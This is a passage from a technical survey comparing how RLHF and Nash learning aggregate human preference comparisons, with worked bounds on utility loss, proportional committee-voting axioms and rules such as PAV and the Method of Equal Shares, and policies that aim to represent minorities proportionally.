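With one answer per person, the data are fair coin flips. They would look the same if any other response were the special one, so even unlimited data can't identify it. Whatever rule a developer uses, it gives at least one response a probability of 1% or less, and that response may be the special one. The rule's average utility is then at most about 0.0099, and it loses a factor of about 2.50. With more responses and a smaller value in place of 0.01, the factor approaches the bound of 2.534.

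The rankings in the running example allow nearly the same loss. Suppose each of the 51 assigns A a utility of 0.008, one of the other 49 assigns B a utility of 1, and all other utilities are zero, with ties broken to match the rankings. At β = 5, A beats B with 50.02% of choices and also beats C. Both RLHF and Nash learning return A, although B's average utility is 2.45 times as high.

In these cases, nearly every response is worth almost nothing to nearly everyone, so a large ratio corresponds to a tiny difference in utility. The difference can be larger in other bad cases. Suppose x and y are the only two responses, and 41% of people value x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 59% value x at 0 and y at 0.35. At β = 5, y wins 50.5% of the comparisons, so both methods return y. Its average utility is 0.21, compared with 0.41 for x.

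A second comparison from the same person can break the tie. In the hundred-response example, if each person compares the special response with two others, and their two answers are independent given their utilities, the special response wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time. Any other response wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time. This small difference becomes clear with enough data. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, and that the time people take to answer may also reveal how strong their preferences are.

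Neither RLHF nor Nash learning uses the fact that several answers came from the same person, so neither benefits from asking each person for more comparisons. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to two or more comparisons per person for every rule that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by majority) a probability of at most 1/m. Raising the value of the ordinary responses slightly above 0.01 makes the special response a Condorcet loser, so any such rule chooses it with probability at most 1/m, even though it is the best response.

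### RLHF without a limit on divergence

Without a limit, RLHF returns the Borda winner, so its loss is the distortion of the Borda rule. That distortion was infinite under exact rankings, but here applying the lemma twice gives a finite bound. Let b be the Borda winner, x* the best response, and U(μ) the average utility of a response drawn from μ.

Responses win half their comparisons on average, so b wins at least half of its comparisons against responses from μ. The lemma then gives 0 ≤ g·U(b) − h·U(μ), so U(μ) ≤ (g/h)·U(b). The Borda score of b is also at least that of x*. Using the lemma's upper bound for b and its lower bound for x*,

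g·U(b) − h·U(μ) ≥ h·U(x*) − g·U(μ).

Rearranging and substituting the bound on U(μ) gives

h·U(x*) ≤ g·U(b) + (g − h)·U(μ) ≤ (g²/h)·U(b).

The loss is therefore at most (g/h)², which grows like β²/4. The ratio is squared because RLHF compares b with x* indirectly, through their results against the responses in the data, and the curvature can distort both results.

Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF can do worse than g/h for every β. An example with β = 5 and three responses, x, y and z, shows how:

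| Share of people | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Suppose y makes up nearly all of the sampled responses, so the Borda scores depend almost entirely on results against y. Response x wins 50.02% of its comparisons with y, and z wins 50.04%, so RLHF returns z. But the average utility of x is 3.4 times that of z, and x would win 50.8% of direct comparisons with z. Nash learning returns x because x beats both y and z. These margins are far too small to detect in any realistic dataset, so the example shows what can happen with perfect data, not what is likely.

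The following table gives the lower bounds produced by the worst utilities in this family of examples. As β grows, the bounds approach β, which is twice the bound for Nash learning.

| β | Nash learning, exact worst case | RLHF, worst case is at least | RLHF, worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.00 |

For small β, the methods are nearly equivalent because the curve is close to straight. For larger β, the worst case for RLHF lies somewhere between β and β²/4, but exactly where is unknown.

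### When the best response is out of reach

Limiting divergence can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially in β. Their construction has three kinds of response, and the following version uses β = 5:

- 97.5% of people value x at 0.2, y at 0 and z at 1.
- 2.5% value y at 1 and the other two at 0.

The best response is z, but the reference policy almost never produces it. It gives x and y about half the probability each, so training can shift probability freely between those two but can barely change the probability of z. Response x is clearly better than y, with an average utility of 0.195 against 0.025. In a direct comparison, 71% of choices would favour x.

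Now suppose that z makes up more than 99.4% of the responses in the comparison data. The reward model then learns about x and y almost entirely from how often they beat z. The large group strongly prefers z to both, where the curve is nearly flat, so raising a response's value from 0 to 0.2 raises this group's chance of choosing it over z only from 0.7% to 1.8%. The small group chooses y over z 99% of the time and is indifferent between x and z. Overall, y beats z 3.1% of the time and x beats z 3.0% of the time, so y gets the higher reward.

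RLHF then moves its weight from x to y and loses a factor of 7.8 in average utility, more than the maximum of 6.42 it can lose without a limit on divergence. Nash learning can't lose more than a factor of 2.53 under any limit. Here it returns x almost all the time because it uses the win rate between x and y directly.

The general construction sets the large group's value for x at 1/β and makes the small group's share proportional to e^−β. The average utility is then of order 1/β for x and e^−β for y, so choosing y loses a factor of order e^β/β. At β = 10, RLHF chooses y even if the small group is only one person in 5,000, and the loss is a factor of 500.

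Something similar could happen if a developer trained a weak model mainly on comparisons with a much stronger model's answers. Evaluators would nearly always prefer the stronger model, so the data would contain little information about which of the weak model's own answers are better. A few evaluators with unusual tastes could then decide how those answers are ranked.

### When developers choose the pairs

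RLHF has another problem when the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, for example when a developer compares each new response only with the previous one. The reward then no longer corresponds to the Borda score, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for every β.

The three-way cycle from earlier shows why. Let each of its three groups value its first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 5, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 61.8% of choices. Add C′, a paraphrase of C that everybody values exactly as much as C, and Z, which is worthless to everybody. The developer collects almost only these four comparisons:

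| Comparison | Share choosing the first response | Reward of the first response minus that of the second |
|---|---|---|
| B with C | 61.8% | +0.48 |
| A with B | 61.8% | +0.48 |
| C′ with A | 61.8% | +0.48 |
| Z with C′ | 19.4% | −1.42 |

The comparisons form a chain, so the Bradley-Terry model can fit all four shares exactly. Adding up the fitted reward differences puts C′ 1.45 above C, even though they are equally good, and Z slightly above C, even though nobody prefers Z to C. If the reference policy produces only C and Z with appreciable probability, RLHF with a weak enough divergence penalty settles on Z and loses all the average utility.

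The proof for Nash learning doesn't assume independent sampling, so its bound still holds without it. But every pair, including C and Z, must sometimes appear, because otherwise the preference model has no direct data on that pair.

### How much mismatch does the exponential loss require?

The exponential construction depends on a large difference between μ and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two are the same. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) answer this for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a learned reward can be. They argue that the mismatch between μ and the reference policy causes the exponential loss, and that disagreement between users isn't enough to cause it. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

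Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio of a response's probability under μ to its probability under the reference policy. Oko and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on distortion for several ranges of the divergence penalty. In a range they consider representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparison data come from the reference policy, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

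The example with x, y and z shows why matching the distributions helps. If the reference policy almost never produces z, data drawn from that policy almost never include z. Nearly all informative comparisons are then between x and y, and RLHF returns x because x wins 71% of them.

The two results are compatible because the original construction uses an enormous mismatch. The learned reward for z is far above the reward for y, which is only slightly above the reward for x. As long as the policy can reach z, RLHF gains more by moving towards z than by shifting probability between x and y. To prevent this, the proof gives z a probability below exp(−2e^β) under the reference policy, which is about 10^−129 at β = 5. The logarithm of the ratio is then exponential in β, so a loss proportional to βB can also be exponential in β.

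*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. For language models, however, B can be large despite the logarithm. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time). If one model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 10% higher than another model does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1^500, and its logarithm is about 48. B has to cover every response, so it can be large even when two models assign similar probabilities to each token. A bound of order βB then isn't very reassuring, though it describes the worst case and real losses may be much smaller.

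Developers who use RLHF have good reason to collect comparisons between responses from the model they are about to train, and should be more careful with comparisons from other models. Weighting the comparisons to resemble the reference policy might also help, but it can't do much for responses that rarely appear in the data.

### What is left of the gap

The remaining difference between the methods depends on how a developer collects the data. The RLHF results in the second and third rows of this table assume reward clipping.

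| Situation | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No divergence limit | about β/2 | between about β and β²/4 |
| Data drawn from the reference policy | at most about β/2 | order β |
| Log ratio of at most B | at most about β/2 | order βB, up to logarithms, in the representative range |
| Any mismatch | at most about β/2 | can be exponential in β |
| Pairs not drawn independently | at most about β/2 | unbounded |

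When the data match the reference policy, the remaining gap between RLHF and Nash learning is a constant factor. The lower bound of about β for unconstrained RLHF still applies, so for ordinary RLHF the factor is at least 2 when β is large. Oko and colleagues show that with reward clipping this factor doesn't grow with β. A worst-case factor of 2 is a weak reason to replace a working training method, and robustness to badly matched data is a better argument for Nash learning.

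That argument assumes the preference model gives the correct win rate for every pair. If z makes up 99.4% of the sampled responses, as in the example above, only about 2 comparisons in 100,000 are between x and y. Nash learning needs those comparisons, or a model that can infer their outcome from other prompts. RLHF reduces everything to one score per response and makes a confident mistake. A preference model trained on the same limited data might make the same mistake. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes enough data on each pair.

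The guarantee also assumes that everyone has the same β, but in practice some evaluators are careful and others are hurried. A hurried evaluator's choices look like those of a careful evaluator who cares less, and neither method can distinguish the two. If β varies from β₁ to β₂, the proof of the lemma still works with the largest tangent slope, β₂/4, and the smallest chord slope, σ(β₁) − ½. When β ranges from 1 to 10, the bound for Nash learning rises to 10.8, more than twice the bound when everyone has β = 10.

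## What does it mean to represent a minority in proportion to its size?

A rule can produce high average utility and still give a large group nothing. In the running example, always returning A gives 49 of a hundred people their worst response. No single response can be 51% A and 49% B, so proportional representation requires an outcome that groups can share, such as a committee (or a slate of several responses), a lottery, or a long series of decisions in which groups take turns. Most of the theory concerns committees.

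### Seats and quotas

Suppose n voters each approve as many candidates as they like, and a rule elects a committee of k. Voters care only about how many of the winners they approve. The quota is n/k, the number of voters per seat.

Suppose 100 voters elect five candidates, so the quota is 20 voters per seat. Sixty voters approve a₁ to a₅, and the other forty approve b₁ to b₅. Approval voting elects the candidates with the most approvals, so the majority gets all five seats. A proportional rule gives three seats to the majority and two to the minority.

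In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014), this idea becomes a set of axioms for voters whose ballots overlap in any way. Later work added an intermediate one, and the usual list is now:

- Justified representation (JR): if at least n/k voters all approve some candidate, at least one of them approves a winner.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR): if at least ℓ · n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least ℓ winners each have an approval from someone in the group.
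- Extended justified representation (EJR): under the same condition, some member of the group approves at least ℓ winners.
- The core: no group of at least t · n/k voters can name t candidates such that every member approves more of them than of the winners.

Each axiom implies the ones above it. In the example, JR rules out only a 5–0 split in either direction, while the other three require a 3–2 split.

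A poor committee can satisfy PJR. Suppose five voters elect five candidates, and each voter approves a personal favourite whom no one else approves, plus five candidates whom everyone approves. Electing the five personal favourites satisfies PJR because the voters together approve all the winners, but each voter approves only one. EJR requires at least one voter to approve all five winners, so at least four winners must be candidates whom everyone approves. In *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, Peters and Skowron (2019) consider this a strong reason to prefer EJR.

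EJR can be satisfied even if only one member of a group does well. Aziz and colleagues considered requiring a representative for every member, but this is impossible in some elections. If four voters elect two candidates, any two voters who agree on a candidate deserve a seat. Suppose the first voter approves x, y and z, and the others approve only x, only y and only z, respectively. The first voter forms a large enough group with each of the others, so representing every member would take three seats.

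### How Proportional Approval Voting satisfies EJR

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) in 1895. A voter who approves j winners contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j points, and PAV elects the committee with the most points. In the example, a third seat for the group of sixty voters adds 60/3 = 20 points, and a second seat for the group of forty adds 40/2 = 20. A fourth seat for the larger group would add only 60/4 = 15. PAV therefore chooses a 3–2 split of the seats, which scores 170 points, over a 4–1 split, which scores 165.

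Aziz and colleagues prove that PAV always satisfies EJR by showing that if a committee violated EJR, another committee would have a higher PAV score. Suppose at least ℓ · n/k voters approve the same ℓ candidates, but each approves at most ℓ − 1 winners. Then one of their shared candidates, c, must have lost.

1. Add c to the committee. This gives each member of the group at least 1/ℓ more points, so the total rises by at least n/k.
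2. The committee now has k + 1 members, and one has to go. If a voter approves j of them, removing any one of those j costs 1/j points. Added up over all the possible removals, each voter therefore loses at most 1 point, and all voters together lose at most n. The cheapest removal costs at most n/(k + 1).
3. Make that removal. The committee has k members again and more points than it started with, which contradicts the choice of the committee with the most points.

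If the first weight is 1, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are the only ones that always give groups the seats they deserve. If any later weight is larger, a big group can take a seat that a small group deserves. If any is smaller, voters who are too few to deserve a seat can take one from a big group that deserves it.

Finding the committee with the most PAV points is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every large election. But the proof that this committee satisfies EJR only compares it with committees that differ by one candidate. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) therefore gives an algorithm that swaps one candidate at a time and reaches EJR without finding the highest-scoring committee.

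### The Method of Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters and Skowron introduced as Rule X, also satisfies EJR. Each voter starts with one unit of virtual money, and electing a candidate costs n/k units. The candidate's supporters split the cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. At each step, the method elects the candidate for whom the largest individual payment is lowest. It stops when no remaining candidate's supporters can cover the cost.

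In the example, a candidate costs 20 units. Each of the sixty voters would pay 1/3 of a unit for one of the a candidates, and each of the forty would pay 1/2 for one of the b candidates. The method elects three of the a candidates, which uses up the sixty voters' money, and then two of the b candidates.

To see why EJR holds, take a group of at least ℓ · n/k voters who share ℓ candidates, and suppose again that each approves at most ℓ − 1 winners. If no member has paid more than 1/ℓ for any winner, each has at least 1/ℓ left, so together they can buy one of their losing shared candidates for at most 1/ℓ each. Because the method chooses the candidate with the lowest maximum payment per voter, nobody pays more than 1/ℓ for the next winner either. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the method can always buy another candidate. But the voters only have enough money for k candidates,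 so this is impossible, and some member of the group must approve at least ℓ winners.

The method can stop before all the seats are full. If the voters split 50–50 instead of 60–40, each side buys two candidates and has 10 units left, so another rule has to fill the fifth seat.

### Where simpler rules fail

| Rule | How it works | Strongest of the four axioms it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Elect the k candidates with the most approvals | None |
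| Sequential PAV | Add one candidate at a time, each time the one that adds most to the PAV score | None |
| Greedy approval voting | Repeatedly elect the candidate with the most approvals from voters who don't yet approve a winner | JR |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | Voters earn money at a steady rate and buy a candidate as soon as its supporters can pay | PJR |
| PAV | Maximise the PAV score | EJR |
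| Method of Equal Shares | Equal budgets, lowest payment first | EJR |

Sequential proportional approval voting (PAV), a shortcut that chooses committee members one at a time, can violate even justified representation (JR) when there are six or more seats. The rule never removes anyone, so a candidate who was a good first choice stays even if they turn out to be a poor fit for the final committee.

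Greedy approval voting has the opposite fault to approval voting, because it spreads seats across too many groups. Suppose there are three seats, 98 voters approve a and b, one approves c, and one approves d. The rule elects a or b first, then c and d, so the 98 voters together get one seat, the same as each of the other two voters.

### Ranked ballots

Rankings don't show which candidates a voter approves, so axioms for ranked ballots define agreement differently. A group solidly supports a set of candidates if every member ranks all of them, in any order, above every other candidate. Proportionality for solid coalitions, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Dummett, requires that if a group of at least ℓ · n/k voters solidly supports a set, at least ℓ candidates from that set win, or all of them if the set has fewer than ℓ.

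The single transferable vote satisfies this requirement when several seats are available. A candidate who reaches the quota is elected and uses up one quota of votes, and the surplus passes to the next choices on those ballots. A solid coalition's votes stay with the candidates it supports until all of them have been elected or eliminated. If the coalition still deserves r seats and only r of its candidates remain, those candidates hold at least r quotas of votes between them. At least one of them must then have reached the quota, so the rule can't eliminate so many that the coalition gets fewer seats than it deserves.

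If the evaluators in the running example choose a slate of two responses, the quota is 50. The 51 solidly support A, so A must be on the slate. The 49 who solidly support B are one short of the quota, so the slate of A and C satisfies this proportionality axiom even though all hundred evaluators prefer B to C. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee Pareto efficiency.

Many election systems use the lower Droop quota, under which a group needs more than n/(k + 1) voters for each seat. This is the lowest threshold that k + 1 separate groups can't all exceed. In this example the quota is 33⅓, so the 49 voters are also entitled to a seat, and only the slate of A and B meets the requirement.

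### What about groups that agree on little?

All the guarantees except the core depend on members approving the same candidates, and real minorities are rarely so uniform. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, twenty voters elect ten candidates, so the quota is 2. Three voters approve x and y, three approve x and z, and the other fourteen approve the same nine candidates. PAV elects x and those nine.

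The first six voters make up 30% of the electorate. With their three seats they could elect x, y and z, and each of them would approve two winners instead of one. This doesn't violate EJR, because x is the only candidate all six approve, but it does mean that the committee is not in the core.

Full justified representation (FJR) also covers this case. If a group of at least t · n/k voters can name t candidates such that each member approves at least ℓ of them, FJR requires some member to approve at least ℓ winners. Members can approve different candidates among the t, so the six voters here qualify with t = 3 and ℓ = 2, and PAV's committee fails FJR. FJR is weaker than the core because it sets the same target ℓ for every member, while the core compares the proposal with the number of winners each member already approves.

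These axioms largely answer the objection, but a group's members must still agree to some extent. If forty of a hundred voters each approve only one candidate, and no two approve the same one, two seats can satisfy only two of them. The group must also be large enough. With five seats, nineteen voters have no guarantee of representation, even if their ballots are identical.

The core may not always require a fair outcome. Peters and Skowron describe six voters who elect twelve candidates. Three of the voters share three candidates and also approve one more each. The other three approve three candidates each and share none. Under PAV, every voter approves three winners. This committee is not in the core, because the first three voters are half of the electorate and could use six seats to elect all six of their candidates, which would give each of them four. In every core committee here, some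 voter approves four winners and another approves at most two. The first group gets more because its members share candidates, so fewer seats are needed to satisfy them. Peters and Skowron conclude that the core is mainly about stability, meaning that no group has a reason to break away, and less about fairness.

### Can the core always be satisfied?

The question of whether every approval election has a core committee has been open for about ten years. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, proved that PAV always finds one for up to seven seats, and that with eight seats at least one of PAV's tied committees is in the core. In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that a core committee exists when voters cast at most seven different ballots, but still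 described the general case as a central open question.

The same three researchers settled it in September with *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026), which proves that a core committee always exists. They report that GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session, and that they then checked and rewrote the argument. The Lean proof assistant has also verified the theorem for the quota n/k.

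The proof gives each voter one unit of money again. Voters pay some of it to winners they approve and keep the rest as a reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet three conditions:

- No voter pays any winner more than that voter's reserve.
- No winner receives more than n/k in total.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them.

To see why, suppose every member of a group approves more candidates in a proposed set of t candidates than in the committee. Each member offers their original payment to every current winner they approve in the proposal, and their whole reserve to every newcomer they approve. Each member approves more of the newcomers than of the winners the proposal drops. Since the reserve is at least as large as any payment, a member's offers to newcomers cover both their payments to the dropped winners and the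 reserve, so each member offers at least one unit in total. But the winners in the proposal receive at most n/k each and the newcomers less than n/k, so the offers add up to less than t · n/k. The group therefore has fewer than t · n/k members, too few to claim t seats.

PAV and the Method of Equal Shares each meet only some of these conditions. If a PAV voter divides the money equally between the reserve and each approved winner, the first and third conditions hold, but some winners may receive too much. Under the Method of Equal Shares, voters may spend everything, leaving no reserve. The new harmonic entropy rule chooses the committee and the payments together, and caps what each winner can receive. Within that cap, it maximises a score that is higher when voters divide their budgets more evenly, and that equals PAV's score when the division is perfectly even. A swap argument like the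 one for PAV then shows that the third condition holds too.

Finding the committee with the highest score is NP-hard, but Becker and colleagues show that a series of single swaps reaches a core committee in polynomial time. A core committee also exists under the Droop quota. *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) uses a similar entropy argument to prove a relaxed version of the existence result for budgets whose projects differ in cost and value.

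### Which committee rules do the axioms separate?

Approval voting and PAV both satisfy anonymity and Pareto efficiency. Each maximises a total that rises whenever a voter gets another approved winner, so any committee that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have a higher total. For approval voting, as *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026) notes, this total is the number of approvals. The two rules still choose different committees on the 60–40 profile, where approval voting returns 5–0 and PAV returns 3–2. JR is enough to distinguish them. The proportional committee receives 260 approvals, 40 fewer than the 5–0 committee.

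PAV and the Method of Equal Shares both satisfy EJR and can both fail the core, yet they can treat the same minority very differently. Peters and Skowron adapt an example that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén published against Thiele's rule in 1899. The example has five seats and 4,000 voters, all of whom approve a consensus candidate. Of these, 3,000 also approve the four candidates of one party, and the other 1,000 also approve the four candidates of another.

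| Rule | Consensus candidate | Larger party | Smaller party |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both committees are in the core, so none of the four axioms can distinguish between them, even in this example. The quota is 800, so the smaller party's supporters can claim only one seat, and they already approve the consensus candidate. PAV in effect counts that candidate against them. Phragmén objected that this punishes a small party for agreeing to a common candidate.

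Peters and Skowron have an axiom that separates the two. Laminar proportionality applies to elections with a clear party structure. It requires that consensus candidates get seats first and that the rest be divided by party size, which gives 3–1 here. The Method of Equal Shares satisfies this axiom and PAV does not, but the Method of Equal Shares can fail Pareto efficiency, which PAV satisfies. Peters and Skowron think the two rules reflect different ideas of proportionality. The Method of Equal Shares gives voters equal power over the seats, while PAV aims for a fair distribution of satisfaction. Adding more axioms can't settle which of these a committee should provide.

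### Fair shares in a lottery

A lottery can divide probability among the alternatives in any proportion. Random dictatorship in effect lets each of n people assign 1/n of the probability to their favourite. If utilities are never negative, everyone's expected utility is at least 1/n of what they would get if their favourite were certain to be chosen, a guarantee called the individual fair share. If a group shares a favourite, the probability that it is chosen is at least the group's share of the population.

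Random dictatorship protects a group much less when its members disagree about favourites. In the earlier profile, a hundred people each have a different favourite and all rank the same compromise second. If each values their favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0, random dictatorship gives each of them an expected utility of 0.01, which is exactly the individual fair share.

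Maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, avoids this. It chooses the compromise with certainty and gives everyone 0.9. More generally, let p be the lottery with the highest Nash welfare and q any other lottery. Moving a little probability from p towards q can't raise the product, or equivalently the average of log uᵢ. Taking the derivative gives

average over all people of uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) ≤ 1.

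In any group that makes up a share s of the population, at least one member gets at least s times their utility from q. Otherwise, each ratio in the group would exceed 1/s, and the average over everybody would exceed 1. This is a group fair share, and it holds for every group and every lottery q, whether or not the members have a common favourite. For a group of one, it is the individual fair share.

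Nash welfare also needs no common scale between people, unlike averaging utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies the product of everyone's utilities by ten for every lottery, so the choice stays the same. Nash welfare does need a meaningful zero and a reliable measure of intensity, while random dictatorship needs only first choices.

In the running example, if utilities are on the unit-range scale and B is worth x to each of the 51, Nash welfare gives A a probability of (0.51 − x)/(1 − x) when x is below 0.51, and otherwise always returns B. If B is worthless to the 51, the result is the same 51–49 lottery as random dictatorship. If x = 0.9, Nash welfare returns B, so each of the 51 gets a utility of 0.9 and each of the 49 gets 1. Random dictatorship would give them expected utilities of 0.951 and 0.49.

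Whether choosing B with certainty represents the 51 is disputed. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that it doesn't, because a good second choice is no substitute for equal influence. They imagine two children sharing a car, one who always gets the second-best seat and another who alternates between the best and the worst. The children's average satisfaction may be similar, but only the second ever gets the best seat. The paper also cites evidence that people value being heard, including an account of a woman who left court angry after the judge dismissed her traffic ticket without listening to her case.

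Caiata and colleagues measure a person's decision share, the probability of getting one of that person's favourites. They prove that maximising the product of decision shares, instead of utilities, lets each person in a group of n people direct exactly 1/n of the probability to their favourites. When everyone has a single favourite, this rule is random dictatorship. Caiata and colleagues accept the lost utility in order to give everyone an equal say. That trade-off is easier to defend when people are choosing who governs them than when they are choosing between two acceptable answers to a question.

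Which rules pass depends on the standard. Kim and colleagues use a test based on first choices, which requires each alternative's probability to be at least some positive fraction of its share of first places. Random dictatorship passes this test. Borda and maximal lotteries are also anonymous and Pareto efficient, but they fail because in the running example each gives one group's favourite no chance. The group fair share can distinguish between their outputs in that example, where Borda returns B and maximal lotteries return A. Always returning A fails whatever x is, because the 49 get nothing, while always returning B passes if the 51 value it at 0.51 or more.

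## Can a policy trained on pairwise comparisons represent minorities proportionally?

Random dictatorship requires knowing everyone's first choice, but preference datasets mostly consist of pairwise comparisons. Kim and colleagues ask how close a policy can come to proportional representation when the developer knows only what share of people prefers one response to another.

### Proportional alignment and bounded manipulation

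Kim and colleagues call their first-choice test population-proportional alignment, and they measure how well a policy does on it. If w(y) is the share of people who rank response y first, a policy π reaches level α when

π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y.

At level 1, the policy must match the first-choice shares exactly. At level 0.5, a response that 40% of people rank first needs a probability of at least 20%. The table shows the highest level that each of several policies reaches in the running example.

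| Policy | A | B | C | Level α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained RLHF (Borda) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Unconstrained Nash learning (maximal lotteries) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 51% | 49% | 0% | 1 |
| Blind choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.65 |
| RLHF with λ = 1 and an even reference policy | 29% | 58% | 13% | 0.56 |

Borda and maximal lotteries therefore fail at every positive level. Every Condorcet-consistent rule also fails when there is a Condorcet winner and somebody has a different favourite, so no rule can satisfy both axioms.

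Kim and colleagues let α vary with the profile and require only that it be positive. The axiom is then very weak, because a rule satisfies it by giving some probability to every response that somebody ranks first. Blind choice satisfies it while giving a third of the probability to C, which everyone ranks below B. RLHF with a strong divergence penalty also satisfies it, but only because the reference policy spreads its probability evenly. The value of α is therefore more informative than whether a rule satisfies the axiom, and it needs to be considered together with Pareto efficiency.

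The measure is also harsh, since it depends entirely on the worst-treated first choice. Ignoring one evaluator's unusual favourite reduces α to 0. A more forgiving score from Caiata and colleagues gives each person an equal share of the probability and adds up how much of it the policy can place on people's favourites. A policy that always returns A scores 0.51.

Kim and colleagues' other axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what people with the same first choice can gain by misreporting their rankings. Whatever they report, the policy must choose their favourite with probability at most γ₁w + γ₂, where w is their true share of the population, γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. This bound is below 1 unless w = 1, so a group can make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone.

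RLHF violates this in the running example. Suppose the 51 who prefer A claim to rank B last. B's Borda total falls from 149 to 98 and C's rises from 49 to 100, while A's stays at 102. Unconstrained RLHF then returns A with certainty instead of B.

Much smaller groups can exploit Nash learning. In one instance of Kim and colleagues' construction, about 34.3% of people rank X first, 32.3% rank Y first and 33.3% rank Z first, and each group splits evenly over the other two responses. X is the Condorcet winner. If Z's supporters all claim to prefer Y to X, Y beats X by a wide margin, X narrowly beats Z, and Z narrowly beats Y. The maximal lottery then gives Z a probability of 94%, up from zero. Under random dictatorship, lying about lower ranks changes nothing, so a group cannot raise its favourite's probability above the share of people who rank it first.

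### Different populations, identical data

Consider two populations that rank X, Y and Z:

| Three camps | Two camps |
|---|---|
| 1/3 rank X over Y over Z | 2/3 rank X over Y over Z |
| 1/3 rank Y over X over Z | 1/3 rank Z over Y over X |
| 1/3 rank Z over X over Y | |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer X to Z, and two thirds prefer Y to Z. A method that uses only these shares must return the same policy for both. Random dictatorship returns each response with probability 1/3 for the population with three camps, but for the one with two camps it returns X with probability 2/3, Z with probability 1/3, and never Y, so no method restricted to pairwise shares can implement it. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the shares here are already exact. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that most of the alignment methods they cover take only pairwise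 shares as input.

A policy can compromise between the two populations. To reach level α for both, it must give X at least ⅔α, and Y and Z at least ⅓α each. These minimums add up to 4α/3, which can't exceed 1, so α can be at most 0.75.

### Caps on the first-choice shares

Kim and colleagues start from a simple observation. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so y's first-choice share can't exceed its win rate against any of them. Its lowest win rate is therefore a cap:

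u(y) = the minimum over z of P(y ≻ z), and w(y) ≤ u(y).

The policy then divides probability in proportion to the caps:

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of all the caps).

Since w(y) is at most u(y), the ratio π(y)/w(y) is at least 1 divided by the sum of the caps. For the populations with two and three camps, the caps are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which sum to 4/3, so the ratio is at least 0.75. This is the best possible level, and the policy reaches it by returning X half the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each.

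In the running example, A's lowest win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.49. C never beats B, so its cap is 0. The caps add up to 1, so the first-choice shares must equal them, and the policy is the same as random dictatorship. A response that everyone ranks below another always has a cap of 0, so the rule is Pareto efficient. It is also monotonic, meaning that moving a response up in somebody's ranking can't lower its probability. According to Kim and colleagues, maximal lotteries are not monotonic.

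The guarantee is weakest when every pair splits evenly. With m responses, each cap is then ½, their sum is m/2, and the guaranteed level is 2/m. The policy never does worse than this, because any two responses' win rates against each other add up to 1, so their caps add up to at most 1 and the average cap can't exceed ½. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise shares can guarantee more than 2/m on every profile, because even splits don't show which response, if any, half of the people rank first, as in the metric model.

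With a hundred responses, 2/m is only 0.02, so a response that half of the people rank first might have a probability of just 1%. Most profiles are less ambiguous. In simulations with 20 alternatives and 1,000 evaluators, whose rankings combined a common quality score with equally large individual variation, the guaranteed level averaged 0.34. A developer can sum the caps for a given prompt to find out how strong the guarantee is before using the policy.

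A group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying about its preferences. The more precise limit is u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the favourite's cap. For B in the running example, this limit is 49%, so B's supporters can't gain by lying.

Two assumptions behind these results are doubtful for language models. One is that the list of responses contains few near-copies. If ten paraphrases replace A and people split evenly between any two of them, each paraphrase has a cap of 0.5 and B still has 0.49. The paraphrases together then get 91% of the probability, while random dictatorship would still give them 51%.

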